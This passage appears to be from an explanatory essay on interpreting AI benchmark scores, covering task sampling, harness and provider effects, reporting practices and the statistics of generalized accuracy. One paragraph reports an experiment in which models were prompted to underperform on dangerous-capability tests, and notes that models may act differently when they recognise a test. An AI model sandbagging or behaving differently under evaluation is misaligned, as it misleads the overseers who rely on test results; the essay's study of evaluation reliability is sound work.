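The calculation also applies only if the bank tests one program. If it tests 20 programs that each fail on 1% of letters, and their failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get a perfect result.

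This method can support claim 4 only if "all tasks" is a population that someone could sample at random. Infinitely many tasks cannot all be equally likely to be drawn, so someone has to choose the probabilities. Limiting the population to tasks that people do at work does not remove the problem. "Prepare the annual accounts" could count as one task or as 400, and a list from 2020 would omit work that exists now. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post, treats the lack of a principled reason for choosing tasks as a warning sign. It is less critical of measures of real-world quantities, such as an agent's profits.

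Simplicity weights do provide the necessary probabilities. An examiner could generate environments from random programs, as Legg and Veness did. A system that succeeded in all 300 environments in a sample would probably fail in less than about 1% of all such environments, weighted by simplicity. This guarantee would be sound, but it would depend on the choice of reference machine, and the sample would almost never include anything as complex as most paid work.

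A hospital or bank would do better to define the tasks it cares about and test the system on a sample of them. The result would be useful to that organisation but would not show that the system succeeds at tasks in general.

### Why failure is harder to interpret than success

If a model solves a problem whose answer it could not have looked up or guessed, it can solve that problem, at least with that harness. A failure does not show that the model cannot solve the problem, because the instructions may have been unclear, the harness may have cut off the answer, or the answer key may be wrong.

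Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives figures for some of these causes. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One model's average score on it ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings for the randomness of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant with so few questions.

The harness, which Epoch AI calls a scaffold, mattered more on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both differences are larger than the leading models' gain on that test in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

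Epoch AI found even larger differences between providers, the companies that run a model on their servers and sell access to it. The Decoder reports that an open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst. Some providers cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. One did not receive the setting that controls how much a model reasons, so performance was the same at all three reasoning levels.

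In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published results. Part of the gap therefore reflects unreliable service, which matters to customers but is not evidence of how much science the model knows.

Published scores are often more consistent than these extremes suggest. In a separate comparison of models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely with its independent results. Careful evaluators seem to reach similar scores on a simple test. Errors are more likely when the model is new, an outside provider runs it, or the task requires tools.

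Failures become better evidence of inability as evaluators rule out other explanations. Advice on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) covers both debugging and capability elicitation, which is the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. No search can cover every harness, and giving GPT-5.4 a workspace was enough to turn most of its failures in esoteric programming languages into successes. An evaluator can report that a model failed with certain tools in a certain number of attempts, but can't conclude that it could never succeed. A company that plans to use exactly those tools may still have reason enough to choose another model.

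A single success also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that models could do the tasks but usually failed. One success in 50 attempts might matter a great deal if the task is breaking into a computer, but very little if it is preparing a tax return.

Some test failures are deliberate. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that such claims require clearly stated conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

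### What to ask about a published score

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from January 2026, divides its recommended practices into three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Readers usually see only the final report, so it needs enough detail for them to judge the earlier stages.

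When a company announces that its model "scores 92% at customer service", readers first need to know what population of tasks the test covers. The test might contain a random sample of last year's requests to one airline, or 100 imaginary requests written by the company's staff. If the staff discarded unclear or hard-to-mark requests, the company should report how many, since real customers will keep sending them.

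Readers also need to know how the developer prepared the model. The developer may have trained it on the test requests, on similar ones or on neither, and may have tried 40 versions before reporting the best. Few developers have disclosed this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a study from October 2024 in which only nine of 30 models came with a report on overlap between their training data and the tests.

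The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time will solve about 83% of them at least once in five independent attempts. Both figures are accurate, but the 30% figure is the relevant one for a customer who gets only one answer. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that evaluators choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report results for those numbers, so that they can't stop when the result looks good.

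The report should also describe the harness and name the exact model version and its provider. Even then, others may be unable to repeat the test without the code. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a study of 24 prominent language model benchmarks found that only four supplied scripts for reproducing their results. If a rival model scored 88% with a different harness, the scores compare two combinations of model and harness, and the rival might score higher if both models used the same harness.

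Finally, the report should give the uncertainty and say which claim it applies to. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. These correspond to claims 1 and 2 respectively.

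Rerunning a test can reduce the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy without doing much to reduce the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. Suppose a model always solves 160 of 200 randomly chosen problems and always fails the other 40. Ten runs will all give 80%, so its accuracy on those 200 is certain. The estimate of its accuracy on similar problems still has a standard error of about 2.8 points, because another 200 might include 35 or 45 that it cannot solve. Only testing the model on more problems would reduce that error.

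NIST compared 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. On that test, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer of the higher-scoring model could then truthfully claim a better result on the test's 198 questions, but would need a larger sample to claim that its model was better at questions of that kind.
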